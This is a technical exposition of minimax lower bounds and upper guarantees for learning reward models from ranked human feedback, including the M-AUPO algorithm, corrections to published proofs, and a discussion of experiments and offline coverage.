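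Now let θ and θ′ differ only in sign i. Then φ_a · δ is ±2μ times entry i of φ_a, and its square is 4μ² times the square of that entry. The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so adding over all d signs gives 4μ² for each option. A list has at most K options, so the total divergence is at most

(K/2) · K · 4μ² = 2K²μ².

This step needs an extra condition when the feedback is a yes-or-no answer whose probability is linear in θ. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that picks a unit vector φ and sees a 1 with probability ½ + θ · φ. The proof uses an upper bound on the KL divergence between two coins. This bound has q(1 − q) in the denominator, so it grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. The proof therefore requires μ to be at most 1/(20√d), which keeps every probability between 0.45 and 0.55. Rankings need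 no such condition, because the bound on the variance holds for every θ.

How much information one query gives can even change how the bound depends on d. Shamir proves that minimising a general convex function from single noisy values takes a number of queries that grows at least as fast as d². *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) shows that if the learner can obtain function values in pairs, its convergence rate is at most a factor of √d worse than with gradients, so the number of queries grows only like d.

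### Step 5: choose μ

Steps 2 to 4 together give Theorem F.1. For every estimator and every way of choosing the lists, there is a θ among the hard cases for which the expected parameter error is at least

(dμ²/2) · [1 − √(2K²Tμ²/d)].

This holds for any μ below 1/√d, so we can pick the value that makes the bound largest. If μ is very small, the learner gets nearly half the signs wrong, but each mistake adds only μ² to the error. If μ is too large, the learner can infer the signs from the rankings. The table shows this trade-off for the running example.

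| μ | Wrong signs, at least | Parameter error, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 41.1 | 0.0041 |
| 0.02795 | 25.0 | 0.0195 |
| 0.037 | 16.9 | 0.0231 |
| 0.05 | 5.3 | 0.0132 |
| 0.056 or more | 0 | 0 |

Lee and colleagues choose μ = √(d/(8K²T)), which is 0.02795 here. This makes the square root in the formula equal to ½, so the learner gets at least a quarter of the signs wrong. The parameter error is then at least dμ²/4, or

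d²/(32K²T).

Increasing μ by one third would maximise the formula and raise the constant from 1/32 to 1/27. In the example, the theorem's condition T ≥ d²/(8K²) requires at least 79 rankings.

With 1,000 rankings, θ has length 0.28 and squared length 0.078. Summed over all 100 signs, the divergence from a single ranking of four items is at most 0.025, so the divergence from the whole dataset is at most 25, or an average of 0.25 per sign. An estimator that ignored the data and returned the zero vector would have a parameter error of 0.078, and no estimator can guarantee an error below a quarter of that.

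The same procedure gives bounds for the other two kinds of feedback:

| Proof | What the learner sees | Divergence per query, all signs | μ² | Parameter error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir | Function value with Gaussian noise | 2μ² | d/(4T) | 0.037 d²/T |
| Wagenmaker and colleagues | Yes or no | 20μ² | d/(700T) | 0.00059 d²/T |
| Lee and colleagues | Ranking of up to K options | 2K²μ² | d/(8K²T) | 0.031 d²/(K²T) |

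All three bounds grow like d²/T. One factor of d comes from the number of signs. The other comes from μ², which can grow in proportion to d because the learner has to divide each query among d signs. *One Policy is Enough* (2022) adapts the procedure to a learner that makes several queries in parallel in every round.

### Step 6: pass from parameter error to the suboptimality gap

The lower bound requires showing that a policy with a small gap would yield an accurate estimate of θ. Theorem F.1 rules out estimators that are too accurate, so it would then also rule out policies whose gap is too small. It isn't enough that a small parameter error guarantees a small gap.

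Lee and colleagues adapt their argument from Wagenmaker and colleagues. Let φ_π be the average feature vector of the answers that the policy gives, and let φ* = θ/(√d·μ) be the feature vector of the best answer. The gap is √d·μ − θ · φ_π. Since φ_π has length at most 1, it can't move a distance r away from φ* without losing reward, and the loss is at least √d·μ·r²/2. A policy with a gap of at most ε therefore has

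r² ≤ 2ε/(√d·μ).

The learner can use such a policy to estimate θ. It searches the 2ᵈ sign patterns for one whose best answer lies within this distance of φ_π, and returns that pattern. (The search may be too slow to run in practice, but the lower bound covers slow methods too.) If the gap is at most ε, the true θ meets this condition. The true θ and the returned pattern are then both close to √d·μ·φ_π, so the parameter error is at most 8√d·μ·ε.

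If the gap is larger than ε, the estimate could be the exact opposite of θ. Every entry is then off by 2μ, and the parameter error is 4dμ². Lee and colleagues use 2dμ² here, which is too small. Wagenmaker and colleagues have the correct value. Let q be the probability that the gap exceeds ε. The expected parameter error is at most 8√d·μ·ε + 4dμ²q, and for some θ it is at least dμ²/4. Solving for q gives

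q ≥ 1/16 − 4√2·K√T·ε/d.

The printed inequality has 1/8 instead of 1/16, and Lee and colleagues use it to choose ε so that q is at least 0.1. With the corrected inequality, q is at least 0.05 whenever ε is at most 0.0022·d/(K√T). To make q at least 0.1 again, we can divide μ by five, which raises the 1/16 to 0.1125, and take a smaller ε. This changes only constants, so the bound is still proportional to d/(K√T).

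The theorem bounds the expected gap, which is at least ε times q. The best choice of ε gives a lower bound of 0.00017·d/(K√T). The constant is this small partly because the proof classifies each policy only as good or bad, without accounting for how bad it is.

A shorter route gives a much better constant. Use θ̂ = √d·μ·φ_π as the estimate, without any search. Since φ_π has length at most 1,

‖θ̂ − θ‖² = dμ²‖φ_π‖² + dμ² − 2√d·μ·(θ · φ_π) ≤ 2√d·μ·(√d·μ − θ · φ_π).

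The last bracket is the gap. The gap is therefore at least the parameter error of θ̂ divided by 2√d·μ. This is true whatever the rankings turn out to be, so it is also true on average, and Theorem F.1 gives an expected gap of at least

d²/(32K²T) ÷ (2√d·μ) = d/(16√2·K√T).

The constant is now 0.044, 256 times larger than before. If the policy always gives the same answer, the inequality becomes an equality, which is a scaled version of the identity 1 − w · v = ‖w − v‖²/2 for unit vectors. *Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2008) uses this identity to prove a lower bound for noisy rewards on the same sphere.

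In the running example, the parameter error is at least 0.0195 and √d·μ is 0.2795, so the expected gap is at least 0.0195/(2 × 0.2795) ≈ 0.035. For the worst θ, the policy therefore loses on average at least about an eighth of the best answer's reward of 0.28. The search argument gives a lower bound of only 0.00014 on the gap.

The fraction of one eighth is the same for every d, K and T. The bound falls with T because μ falls. The reward at stake is √d·μ, which shrinks like 1/√T, while the parameter error is proportional to μ² and shrinks like 1/T. Lee and colleagues' choice of μ is the best one for this argument, because a larger μ would raise the bound on the parameter error slightly but raise the divisor 2√d·μ by more.

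### Common errors

μ has to shrink as T grows, because with a fixed μ the bound eventually drops to zero. In the running example with μ = 0.1, the bound is zero from 313 rankings onwards. The hard θ therefore has to change with T, and the theorem doesn't provide a single θ that is hard for every T. For a fixed θ on the sphere, the gap can shrink faster than 1/√T. A policy that picks the best answer according to θ̂ has a gap of at most twice the parameter error divided by the length of θ, so if the parameter error falls like 1/T, the gap does too.

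Assuming that each of the d directions receives a d-th of the queries gives the right bound for the sign patterns, because all entries have the same size and an even split is the learner's best strategy. For other classes of θ, this assumption ignores adaptivity and can give a bound that is too high. If θ has a few large entries and many zeros, an adaptive learner may find the large entries early and use the remaining queries on them. Arias-Castro and colleagues note that it can then achieve a far smaller error than a learner with fixed queries. A proof that assumes an even split would wrongly rule out that smaller error.

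**Bounding the wrong loss.** Regret measures the average loss over all the options the learner tries, whereas the suboptimality gap measures only the loss of its final choice. For a class of quadratic functions, Shamir shows that the smallest achievable error of the final choice after T queries is of order d²/T, while the smallest achievable average regret is of order d/√T. With d = 100 and a million queries, these are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants. They differ because queries far from the minimum are more informative but have a high loss, which counts towards regret but not towards the final error.

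For convex functions, a lower bound on the final error is also a lower bound on average regret, because the learner can return the average of all the points it has tried, and the error of that point is at most the average regret. The reverse doesn't hold, so a lower bound on regret doesn't prove that the final choice must be poor.

Similarly, parameter error is the wrong loss when the set of answers is small. Step 6 works because the sphere contains an answer in every direction, so any error in the direction of θ̂ makes the policy choose an answer with a lower reward. With only a few answers, the policy can still choose the best one even when θ̂ is far from θ.

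## Checking whether the bound is tight

A lower bound is tight if some method has an error of the same order. By the central bound, no method can guarantee a suboptimality gap below a constant times d/(K√T), where d is the number of features, K the largest list length and T the number of rankings. Lee and colleagues also give an algorithm, M-AUPO, with a guaranteed gap of about d/√(KT), which is larger by a factor of √K. A more careful version of the lower-bound proof raises the lower bound by this factor, so the guarantee has the right dependence on K and the published lower bound is not tight.

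### Guarantees that worsen as lists get longer

Earlier algorithms for choosing lists had guarantees that get worse as the list length K grows. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) considers a fixed collection of questions with K answers each. The learner decides how often to show each question before it sees any rankings. The paper's algorithm, Dope, sums the matrices (φ_a − φ_b)(φ_a − φ_b)ᵀ for every pair of answers on the same list, weighted by how often the learner will show that list. It then chooses the frequencies that maximize the determinant of the sum (a D-optimal design).

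Suppose 999 of 1,000 lists compare answer A with answer C, and the last list compares answer B with C. A learner that picks lists at random shows the last list about once in 1,000 rounds, so it learns B's reward very slowly. The D-optimal design shows that list half the time. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that a D-optimal design also minimises the largest uncertainty about any list, and that it needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different lists.

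Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, let the learner form any list of K items from a pool of N. With 100 items and lists of five, there are about 75 million possible lists, too many to compare at every step of the optimisation. Their algorithm, DopeWolfe, repeatedly shifts some weight to whichever list in a random sample would raise the determinant fastest.

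Mukherjee and colleagues guarantee that the squared errors in the estimated reward differences, summed over all pairs in any list, are at most K⁶d²/T, ignoring constants and logarithms. A list has about K²/2 pairs, so the bound per pair grows like K⁴. Thekumparampil and colleagues build on this result, and their bound for an average pair of items is also of order K⁴d²/T, so raising K from 2 to 10 multiplies this bound by 625.

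One reason is that Thekumparampil and colleagues use a very pessimistic estimate of the information in a ranking, taken from Zhu and colleagues. The estimate equals exp(−4)/[2K(K − 1)] times the sum of the pair matrices. For feature vectors of length 1 that average to zero, its trace falls from 0.018 for a pair to 0.010 for a list of nine, while the true trace with equal rewards rises from 1 to 6.94.

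In their experiments, Thekumparampil and colleagues needed fewer rankings when K was larger, the opposite of what their bound suggests. They also give a guarantee for the share of item pairs that the learner puts in the wrong order. They call it "likely near-optimal" because it resembles a known rate for a related problem, but they don't prove a lower bound.

### How M-AUPO works

M-AUPO stands for "Maximizing Average Uncertainty for Preference Optimization". It keeps an estimate θ̂ of the parameter vector and a matrix H that adds up the information from every choice the person has made. H starts as a multiple of the identity matrix so that it is invertible from the beginning. After each choice in a ranking, M-AUPO moves θ̂ one step in a direction that makes the choice more probable, with smaller steps in directions where H is already large. The computation per update does not grow with the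 number of earlier rankings, as it would if M-AUPO refitted θ̂ to all the data after every ranking.

Lee and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ) ≤ β²,

where β² is proportional to d, up to logarithms and powers of B, the limit on the length of θ. If two answers have feature difference ψ, the estimate of their difference in reward is then off by at most β√(ψᵀH⁻¹ψ). The square root is the uncertainty of the pair.

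For a whole list S, M-AUPO calculates the average uncertainty

f(S) = trace(H⁻¹ I(S)) / |S|.

Here I(S) is the Fisher information that a ranking of S would provide if θ̂ were correct, and |S| is the number of answers in S. The factor H⁻¹ gives the most weight to directions in which the learner's estimate is least certain. M-AUPO builds the list greedily, including the most uncertain pair and adding answers one at a time until it has K answers or any further answer would lower the average.

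The information in a ranking grows faster than the list does, so dividing by |S| does not generally favour short lists. With equal rewards and well-spread features, the trace per answer rises from 0.5 for a pair to 0.64 for a list of four and 0.77 for a list of nine. M-AUPO therefore usually fills the list, unless the remaining answers are nearly redundant.

### What M-AUPO guarantees

If M-AUPO shows the lists S₁, …, S_T, its gap is with high probability at most

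(d/T) · √(1/|S₁| + … + 1/|S_T|) + d²K⁴ exp(6B)/T,

up to constants, logarithms and powers of B. When every list has K answers, the first term equals d/√(KT). It comes from four steps.

1. The policy gives the answer with the highest estimated reward. Its loss is at most β times the uncertainty of the pair formed by this answer and the truly best one.
2. M-AUPO started from the most uncertain pair and never let the average fall. The squared uncertainty of the pair in step 1 is therefore at most a constant times the average uncertainty f(S) of the list it showed.
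3. Every ranking adds to H, so uncertainty can't stay high. Over all T rounds, the total uncertainties |S|·f(S) add up to about d, ignoring logarithms. With full lists, the averages f(S) add up to about d/K.
4. The squared uncertainty in a typical round is then about d/(KT). Taking the square root and multiplying by β, which is about √d, gives d/√(KT).

The list length enters in step 3. A ranking of K answers has K times the average uncertainty f(S), so it uses up the fixed total of about d that much faster.

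The published proof needs a small repair. It compares the final policy's gap over all prompts with its average loss on the T prompts in the data, and treats the difference as a sum of unpredictable errors. This fails because the learner fitted the final policy to rankings of those same prompts. The argument holds if the learner instead outputs its policy from a randomly chosen round, because the learner fixed that policy before the round's prompt arrived. The difference then adds a term of order B/√T. The bound's first term is of at least that order when K is at most d², and the extra term disappears if there is only one prompt.

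### Warm-up rounds and the exponential factor

Step 2 assumes the two answers have similar rewards. If their rewards are far apart, the slope of the logistic curve can be as small as about exp(−2B), and the constant in step 2 could then contain a factor as large as exp(2B).

Lee and colleagues avoid the dependence on B by dividing the rounds into two groups. They do this only in the proof, so the algorithm doesn't need to know which group a round belongs to. A warm-up round is one in which some pair of answers still has an uncertainty of at least 1/(3√2·Kβ). In every other round, the estimated difference in reward between any two answers is within 1/K of the truth, so the answer that the policy picks is at most 1/K worse than the best one. Since K is at least 2, their rewards differ by at most 0.5. Over that range the slope is at least 0.235, close to its maximum of 0.25, so the constant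 in step 2 no longer depends on B.

The proof can assume the largest possible loss in each warm-up round because the number of such rounds is limited. Each one includes the most uncertain pair in the list, and the ranking reduces that pair's uncertainty. The proof allows about d²K⁴ exp(6B) warm-up rounds, and averaging their losses over T rounds gives the second term of the guarantee.

The first term falls as 1/√T and the second as 1/T, so the first eventually dominates. The two are equal at about d²K⁹ exp(12B) rankings, ignoring constants and logarithms. For five features, pairs and B = 1, that is about two billion rankings. For 100 features and lists of four, with the same B, it is about 4 × 10¹⁴. The exponential factor no longer affects the rate, but it raises the number of rankings needed before the rate applies. For a version of M-AUPO based on rank-breaking, Lee and colleagues state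 a bound with the same first term and a second term without the factor K⁴. This reduces the number of rankings in the five-feature example from two billion to eight million.

Lee and colleagues note that most existing analyses of learning from preferences could divide the rounds in this way without changing the algorithm. By their account, the exponential factor in the main term of the existing guarantees came from loose analysis and is not inherent to the learning problem.

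### A factor of √K between the bounds

The lower bound is d/(K√T) and the main term of the guarantee is d/√(KT). Leaving constants aside, the guarantee is twice as large as the lower bound for lists of four and three times as large for lists of nine. The difference matters more when planning how many rankings to collect, because the number needed to reach a given gap is proportional to 1/K² under the lower bound and 1/K under the guarantee. If the lower bound were achievable, replacing pairs with lists of ten could cut the number of rankings by a factor of 25, compared with a factor of 5 under the guarantee.

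Lee and colleagues describe the difference between the bounds inconsistently. In the abstract, they call the lower bound "near-matching". In their list of contributions, they give the difference as a factor of K, which is right for the number of rankings but not for the gap. In the discussion after the theorem, they say the bounds match when every list has K answers, which is wrong for any K above a constant.

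The closest later papers don't settle whether the bound is tight. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, extend guarantees without the exponential factor from linear rewards to general classes of reward function, but they study only pairwise comparisons, for which √K is a constant. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) cites Lee and colleagues' paper on the benefit of longer rankings but doesn't change either bound.

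*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds for learning to order items from full rankings, but each item has its own utility rather than a reward based on shared features. The number of rankings must grow like V/ε², where V is the variance of the noise in the person's judgements and ε is the tolerated error in utility. The hard cases use the noise distribution that produces the Plackett-Luce model. The result settles the dependence on ε but not how d and K combine when the reward is linear.

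### Where the lower-bound proof loses information

A Fisher information calculation suggests that the guarantee has the right rate. With well-spread features and nearly equal rewards, the Fisher information matrix for a ranking of K answers has a trace of roughly K. If T rankings spread their information evenly over d directions, each direction receives about KT/d. The squared error is then about d/(KT) per direction and d²/(KT) in total. The published lower bound on the parameter error is of order d²/(K²T), which is smaller by a factor of K.

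The loss occurs in the KL lemma, whose proof replaces the probability of picking each option with 1 at every stage of the ranking. When m options are left, this probability is typically about 1/m, and many options have already been picked. For four options with equal rewards, the figures for any one option are as follows.

| Options left | Chance that the option is still there | Chance of being picked if it is | Product | Value in the published proof |
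|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Total | | | 1 | 4 |

The products add up to 1 because the person picks every option exactly once. The total is still 1 when the rewards are unequal, although the individual products then differ. The published proof uses a total of K instead, so its bound on the divergence is about K times too large.

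This doesn't yet prove a better lemma. The divergence involves choice probabilities at a parameter between θ and θ′, while the rankings come from θ. The simplest way to handle this mismatch is to bound every choice probability in advance. Suppose all rewards on the list lie between −b and b under both parameters. Let n be the number of options on the list, δ = θ′ − θ and α = exp(−2b).

1. With m options left, the probability of picking any one of them is at most exp(b)/[m exp(−b)] = exp(2b)/m. The stage therefore contributes at most exp(2b)/(2m) times the sum of (φ_a · δ)² over the options still there.
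2. With j options left, the person picks a given option with probability at least α/j. The chance that it is among the last m is therefore at most the product of (1 − α/j) for j from m + 1 to n. Since 1 − x is at most exp(−x), and the sum of 1/j over this range is at least ln[(n + 1)/(m + 1)], the product is at most [(m + 1)/(n + 1)]^α.
3. Combining these limits, the coefficient of (φ_a · δ)² for each option is at most exp(2b)/2 times the sum of (1/m)·[(m + 1)/(n + 1)]^α, for m from 2 to n. The stage with one option left adds nothing because its outcome is certain.
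4. For m ≥ 2, 1/m is at most 1.5/(m + 1). Comparing the sum with an integral then shows that it is at most 1.5/α = 1.5 exp(2b).

The coefficient is therefore at most 0.75 exp(4b). Rounding up gives

KL ≤ exp(4b) · Σ (φ_a · δ)²,

where the sum runs over the whole list. The published lemma has K/2 in place of exp(4b).

The rest of the lower-bound proof stays the same. With entries of size μ in θ, the divergence from one list, added up over all d signs, is at most 4 exp(4b)Kμ², compared with 2K²μ² before. The choice μ = √(d/(16 exp(4b)KT)) again makes the learner get at least a quarter of the signs wrong. The short route from parameter error to the gap then gives an expected gap of at least √d·μ/8, which is

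d / (32 exp(2b)√(KT)).

The rewards in the hard cases lie between −√d·μ and √d·μ, so √d·μ must be at most b. This requires T ≥ d²/(16b² exp(4b)K).

We can choose b freely. With b = 1, the bound is d/(236√(KT)), which exceeds the published bound (with the constant of 0.044 from the short route) only for lists of more than about 100 answers. With b = 1/4, the bound is d/(53√(KT)), which exceeds the published bound for lists of six or more. The rate is right, but the exponential constant offsets the benefit at list lengths people can rank.

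### A sharper bound without the exponential constant

The exponential constant comes from assuming the worst probability at every stage. We can avoid the stages by describing the Plackett-Luce model as a race whose finishing order is the ranking. Each option's finishing time is exponentially distributed, with rate equal to the exponential of its reward. As in Hajek and colleagues' argument, the ranking can't carry more information than the finishing times, so the divergence between two distributions of rankings is at most the divergence between the corresponding distributions of finishing times.

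If an option's reward changes by x, the divergence between its two finishing-time distributions is

exp(x) − 1 − x.

For small x this is about x²/2, and whenever x lies between −1 and 1 it is at most 0.72x². The finishing times are independent, so their divergences add up. With x_a = φ_a · (θ′ − θ), this gives

KL ≤ 0.72 · Σ (φ_a · (θ′ − θ))²

for any list on which no option's reward changes by more than 1. The rewards themselves can be as large as we like.

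The new lower bound follows in five steps.

1. As in the published proof, the squares of x_a add up to 4μ² for each option over all d signs. The total divergence for a list is therefore at most 0.72 × 4Kμ², which is less than 3Kμ².
2. The averaged form of Pinsker's inequality, which also covers adaptive querying, limits the differences D_i that measure how well the learner can tell each sign: D₁² + … + D_d² ≤ 1.5KTμ².
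3. Choose μ = √(d/(6KT)). The squares then add up to at most d/4, and the learner gets at least a quarter of the signs wrong on average.
4. Each wrong sign costs at least μ², so the parameter error is at least dμ²/4 = d²/(24KT).
5. The gap is at least the parameter error divided by 2√d·μ. This gives √d·μ/8 = d/(8√6·√(KT)), and 8√6 is slightly less than 20.

To keep the length of θ at or below 1, we need T ≥ d²/(6K). If d is at least 4, μ is then at most 1/2, so no reward changes by more than 1, as the divergence bound requires. For d ≥ 4 and T ≥ d²/(6K), every method therefore has an expected gap of at least

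d / (20√(KT))

for at least one θ of length at most 1.

The lower bound has the same dependence on d, K and T as M-AUPO's main term with full lists, apart from logarithmic factors. No method can achieve the rate d/(K√T) in the worst case. The dependence on B remains open, because M-AUPO's guarantee contains powers of B in its first term and an exponential in B in its second, while the lower bound contains neither.

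For the running example of 100 features, lists of four and 1,000 rankings, the new bound on the gap is 0.079, compared with 0.035 from the published bound with the short route. Rearranging the new bound shows that guaranteeing a gap of g takes at least d²/(400Kg²) rankings, for any g up to 0.12. Doubling the list length halves this minimum instead of dividing it by four.

### Experiments with simulated rankings

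Lee and colleagues compared M-AUPO with three other ways of choosing lists. DopeWolfe is the D-optimal design algorithm. Uniform shows K randomly chosen answers. Best&Ref always shows two answers, the one with the highest estimated reward and a random one. A computer generated every ranking from known rewards.

The synthetic problems had five features, 100 answers and 200 rounds, and Lee and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs. The main problem had 100 prompts with unevenly distributed features. M-AUPO's gap fell as K rose from 2 to 10.

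Further experiments used questions from two public datasets, TREC-DL with 100 candidate answers per question and NECTAR with seven. The features were the 2,048 outputs of the last hidden layer of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. A reward model based on another language model, Mistral 7B, supplied the true rewards. Averaged over ten runs of 20,000 rounds each, the gap again fell as K rose, this time from 2 to 7.

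The table gives the gaps after the last round, with lists of five for the synthetic problem and lists of three for the two datasets. (Best&Ref used pairs throughout.)

| Method | Synthetic, Plackett-Luce fit | Synthetic, rank-breaking fit | TREC-DL | NECTAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DopeWolfe | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Best&Ref | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Uniform | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
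| M-AUPO | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Lee and colleagues rescaled the gaps for the two datasets, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The figures are averages of the loss over all rounds, including the early ones in which the learner knew little, so they differ slightly from the suboptimality gap in the theorems.

M-AUPO's lead is largest when the choice of which answers to rank matters most. In a synthetic problem where most feature vectors were nearly perpendicular to θ, random lists gave little information about the reward, and Uniform did much worse than M-AUPO. On NECTAR, with only seven answers to choose from, the methods performed much more similarly.

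The comparison with DopeWolfe is less informative, because DopeWolfe treats each prompt separately and can't transfer what it learns between prompts. It did slightly better than M-AUPO in the synthetic problem with a single prompt. The hard cases behind the lower bound also have a single prompt, so this experiment resembles them most. On TREC-DL, there are 161,700 possible lists of three, and Lee and colleagues limited DopeWolfe to a sample of 1,000 at a time to keep its running time manageable. Even on the small synthetic problem with lists of ten, DopeWolfe took 331 seconds for 200 rounds, while the Plackett-Luce version of M-AUPO took 7.

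Longer lists also helped Uniform and DopeWolfe, so the benefit doesn't depend on M-AUPO's rule for choosing answers. Lee and colleagues take the benefit as a sign that DopeWolfe's guarantee is loose.

In the synthetic experiments, M-AUPO filled its lists for K up to 10. When Lee and colleagues allowed 50 answers, the Plackett-Luce version used only 19 on average. On NECTAR, it used an average of 4.5 answers at K = 5 and 4.8 at K = 7. Because the guarantee depends on actual list lengths, it improves very little when the limit rises from 5 to 7.

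The experiments on the two datasets used fewer prompts than the datasets' size suggests. Lee and colleagues sampled 5,000 prompts from each, but in every round they drew the prompt's position in the list from an exponential distribution with rate 0.1. Taken literally, this means that 99% of the rounds used about the first 46 prompts. On NECTAR, those prompts have only 322 answers in total, so their feature vectors span at most 322 of the 2,048 dimensions.

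This makes the problem much easier than the worst case. With 2,048 features and lists of three, the sharper lower bound applies from about 233,000 rankings. With 20,000 rankings, a learner facing the hardest θ of length 1 would still lose at least 0.12 in reward on average, where the best answer has a reward of at most 1.

The experiments don't show whether the gap falls like 1/√K or 1/K. Between K = 2 and K = 10, the gap would shrink by a factor of 2.2 at a rate of 1/√K and by a factor of 5 at a rate of 1/K. Lee and colleagues plot the gap for each list length but don't estimate a rate. Even a measured rate would apply only to the rewards and answers they tested, so a gap that fell like 1/K on easy data would not contradict the worst-case bound.

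## Bounds for fixed datasets, partial answers and other goals

The lower bound of order d/√(KT) applies when the reward is linear, the rankings are full and the learner chooses the lists. The rate differs in other settings, mostly because the data may contain more or less information about the rewards that matter, and because the same estimation error may lead to a larger or smaller loss of reward.

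### Datasets the learner did not choose

The bound still holds when someone else picked the lists in advance, because a fixed sequence of lists is one of the strategies it covers. A fixed dataset can be much worse than that, however, if it contains little evidence about the best answers. Zhu and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, Λ. Suppose the data are T pairwise comparisons, and let ψ be the difference between the two feature vectors in a pair. Let Σ be the average of ψψᵀ over the dataset, and φ* the feature vector of the best answer, averaged over prompts. Then

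Λ² = φ*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ*.

Λ is large when φ* points in a direction along which the compared answers hardly differ. For any d > 6 and Λ ≥ 2, and enough data, Zhu and colleagues prove that every method has a gap of at least

c · Λ√(d/T)

on some problem whose coverage coefficient is at most Λ.

Their hard cases have d/3 prompts with three answers each, A, B and C. C's features are all zero, so its reward is 0, while A and B each have a feature of their own. The learner knows B's reward. A's reward is either Δ higher or Δ lower than B's, and the learner must guess which for each prompt. In the data, A and B are compared only with C, and A appears in a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons. That leaves n = 6T/(dΛ²) comparisons involving A per prompt. As with detecting a coin's bias from n flips, the learner can't reliably tell whether A's reward is the higher or the lower one if Δ is much smaller than 1/√n,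 which is of order Λ√(d/T).

Half of the comparisons involve A when Λ = 2, but only 2% do when Λ = 10. The bound on the gap is then five times as high, and the learner needs 25 times as much data to get the same bound.

The theorem's condition on the amount of data is too weak. It only requires T to be of order dΛ², but the proof assumes that Δ is below 1/(6d), which takes about 12d³Λ² comparisons. The construction adds a constant 1/d to the rewards of A and B. Without this constant, about 1.6d²Λ² comparisons are enough to keep the length of θ at or below 1.

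The factor √d is consistent with the factor d in the central bound because Λ can itself depend on d. For example, suppose one prompt has a full unit sphere of answers and the dataset compares random pairs of them. The feature differences have an average squared length of 2, spread evenly over d directions, so Σ is 2/d times the identity matrix and Λ = √(d/2). The bound is then of order d/√T, which is again linear in d. No other dataset covers the sphere much better. Feature differences have length at most 2, so the diagonal entries of Σ add up to at most 4, and Σ has a value of at most 4/d in some direction. If the best answer lies in that direction, Λ is at least √d/2.

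In the hard cases with d/3 prompts, Λ can stay at 2 however many features there are. φ* is short because it averages over all the prompts, and this offsets the thin coverage of each feature. A mistake about one feature also affects only one prompt in these cases, whereas on the sphere every feature affects the choice of the single best answer.

### Why the greedy policy can fail

The obvious way to use a fixed dataset is to fit θ by maximum likelihood and give the answer with the highest estimated reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem in which this policy has an expected gap of at least 0.1 however large the dataset is. The problem has one prompt, four answers and θ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Of the T comparisons in the data, T − 1 are between A and B, and one is between B and C. The last column gives the estimates for large T if B wins the comparison with C.

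| Answer | Features | True reward | Estimate if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A and B differ only in the second feature, so the many comparisons between them give an accurate estimate of its weight but no information about the first feature's weight. The only evidence about the first feature is the single comparison of B with C, which B wins with probability 0.27 although its reward is 1 lower than C's. If B wins, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limit on the length of θ allows (2 in this example), and the greedy policy picks A, whose reward is 1 lower than D's. For large T the expected gap is therefore about 0.27, well above the 0.1 in the theorem.

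A pessimistic policy avoids this mistake. It works in three steps.

1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood, as before.
2. Form a confidence set, which contains every θ for which (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ) is below a threshold of order d/T.
3. Give each policy the lowest value it has for any θ in the set, and choose the policy for which this value is highest.

In the example, the confidence set contains the true θ with high probability, so A's lowest value over the set is at most −0.9. D's value depends only on the second feature, which is estimated accurately from the data, so its lowest value approaches 0.1 as T grows. The pessimistic policy therefore picks D once T is large enough, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the policy's gap shrinks like 1/√T.

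In general, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most the gap between the best policy's true value and the pessimistic estimate of that value. This gap is of order Λ√(d/T), which matches the lower bound apart from a factor exponential in B, the limit on the length of θ. The data only have to cover the best policy and can be arbitrarily sparse elsewhere, because a pessimistic learner avoids answers whose rewards are too uncertain.

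Rankings depend only on differences in reward, so the features should be measured relative to a reference vector v. If two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives no information about the first feature, and without a reference vector the first answer appears to have no coverage. If v is the second answer's feature vector, the first feature cancels and the coverage coefficient is at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

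The example shows that the greedy policy can fail on a large dataset when a decisive comparison is rare. It fails "however large the dataset" only because the comparison of B and C is never repeated. With five comparisons of B and C, the chance that B wins most of them is 12%, and with 15 it is below 3%. If every pair's share of the dataset stays fixed as the dataset grows, maximum likelihood recovers the reward differences that matter here, and the greedy policy succeeds too.

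### Options without features

If each option has a reward of its own, unrelated to the others, θ is simply the list of rewards and d is the number of options. In *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, Hajek and colleagues prove two lower bounds on the parameter error for rankings of subsets. Let c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ c_d be the numbers of lists in which the options appear, and let every reward lie between −b and b. For any estimator there are rewards for which the expected squared error is at least

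(1/c₂ + … + 1/c_d) / [2 + 2π²/(b²(c₁ + c₂))].

This is the oracle bound, which comes from letting the learner see the hidden scores behind the rankings. The sum starts at the second option because the rewards add up to zero, so the others determine one of them. The term with b accounts for information available before any data, and its effect shrinks as the options appear more often.

The options' appearance counts add up to KT, and the sum of their inverses is smallest when the counts are equal. The bound is then roughly d²/(2KT), the same rate as for a linear reward on the sphere. With 100 options, 1,000 lists of four, b = 1 and equal counts, each option appears 40 times and the squared error is at least 1.10, which is a root-mean-square error of about 0.1 per option. If half of the options appear 10 times and the other half 70 times, the bound rises to 1.88.

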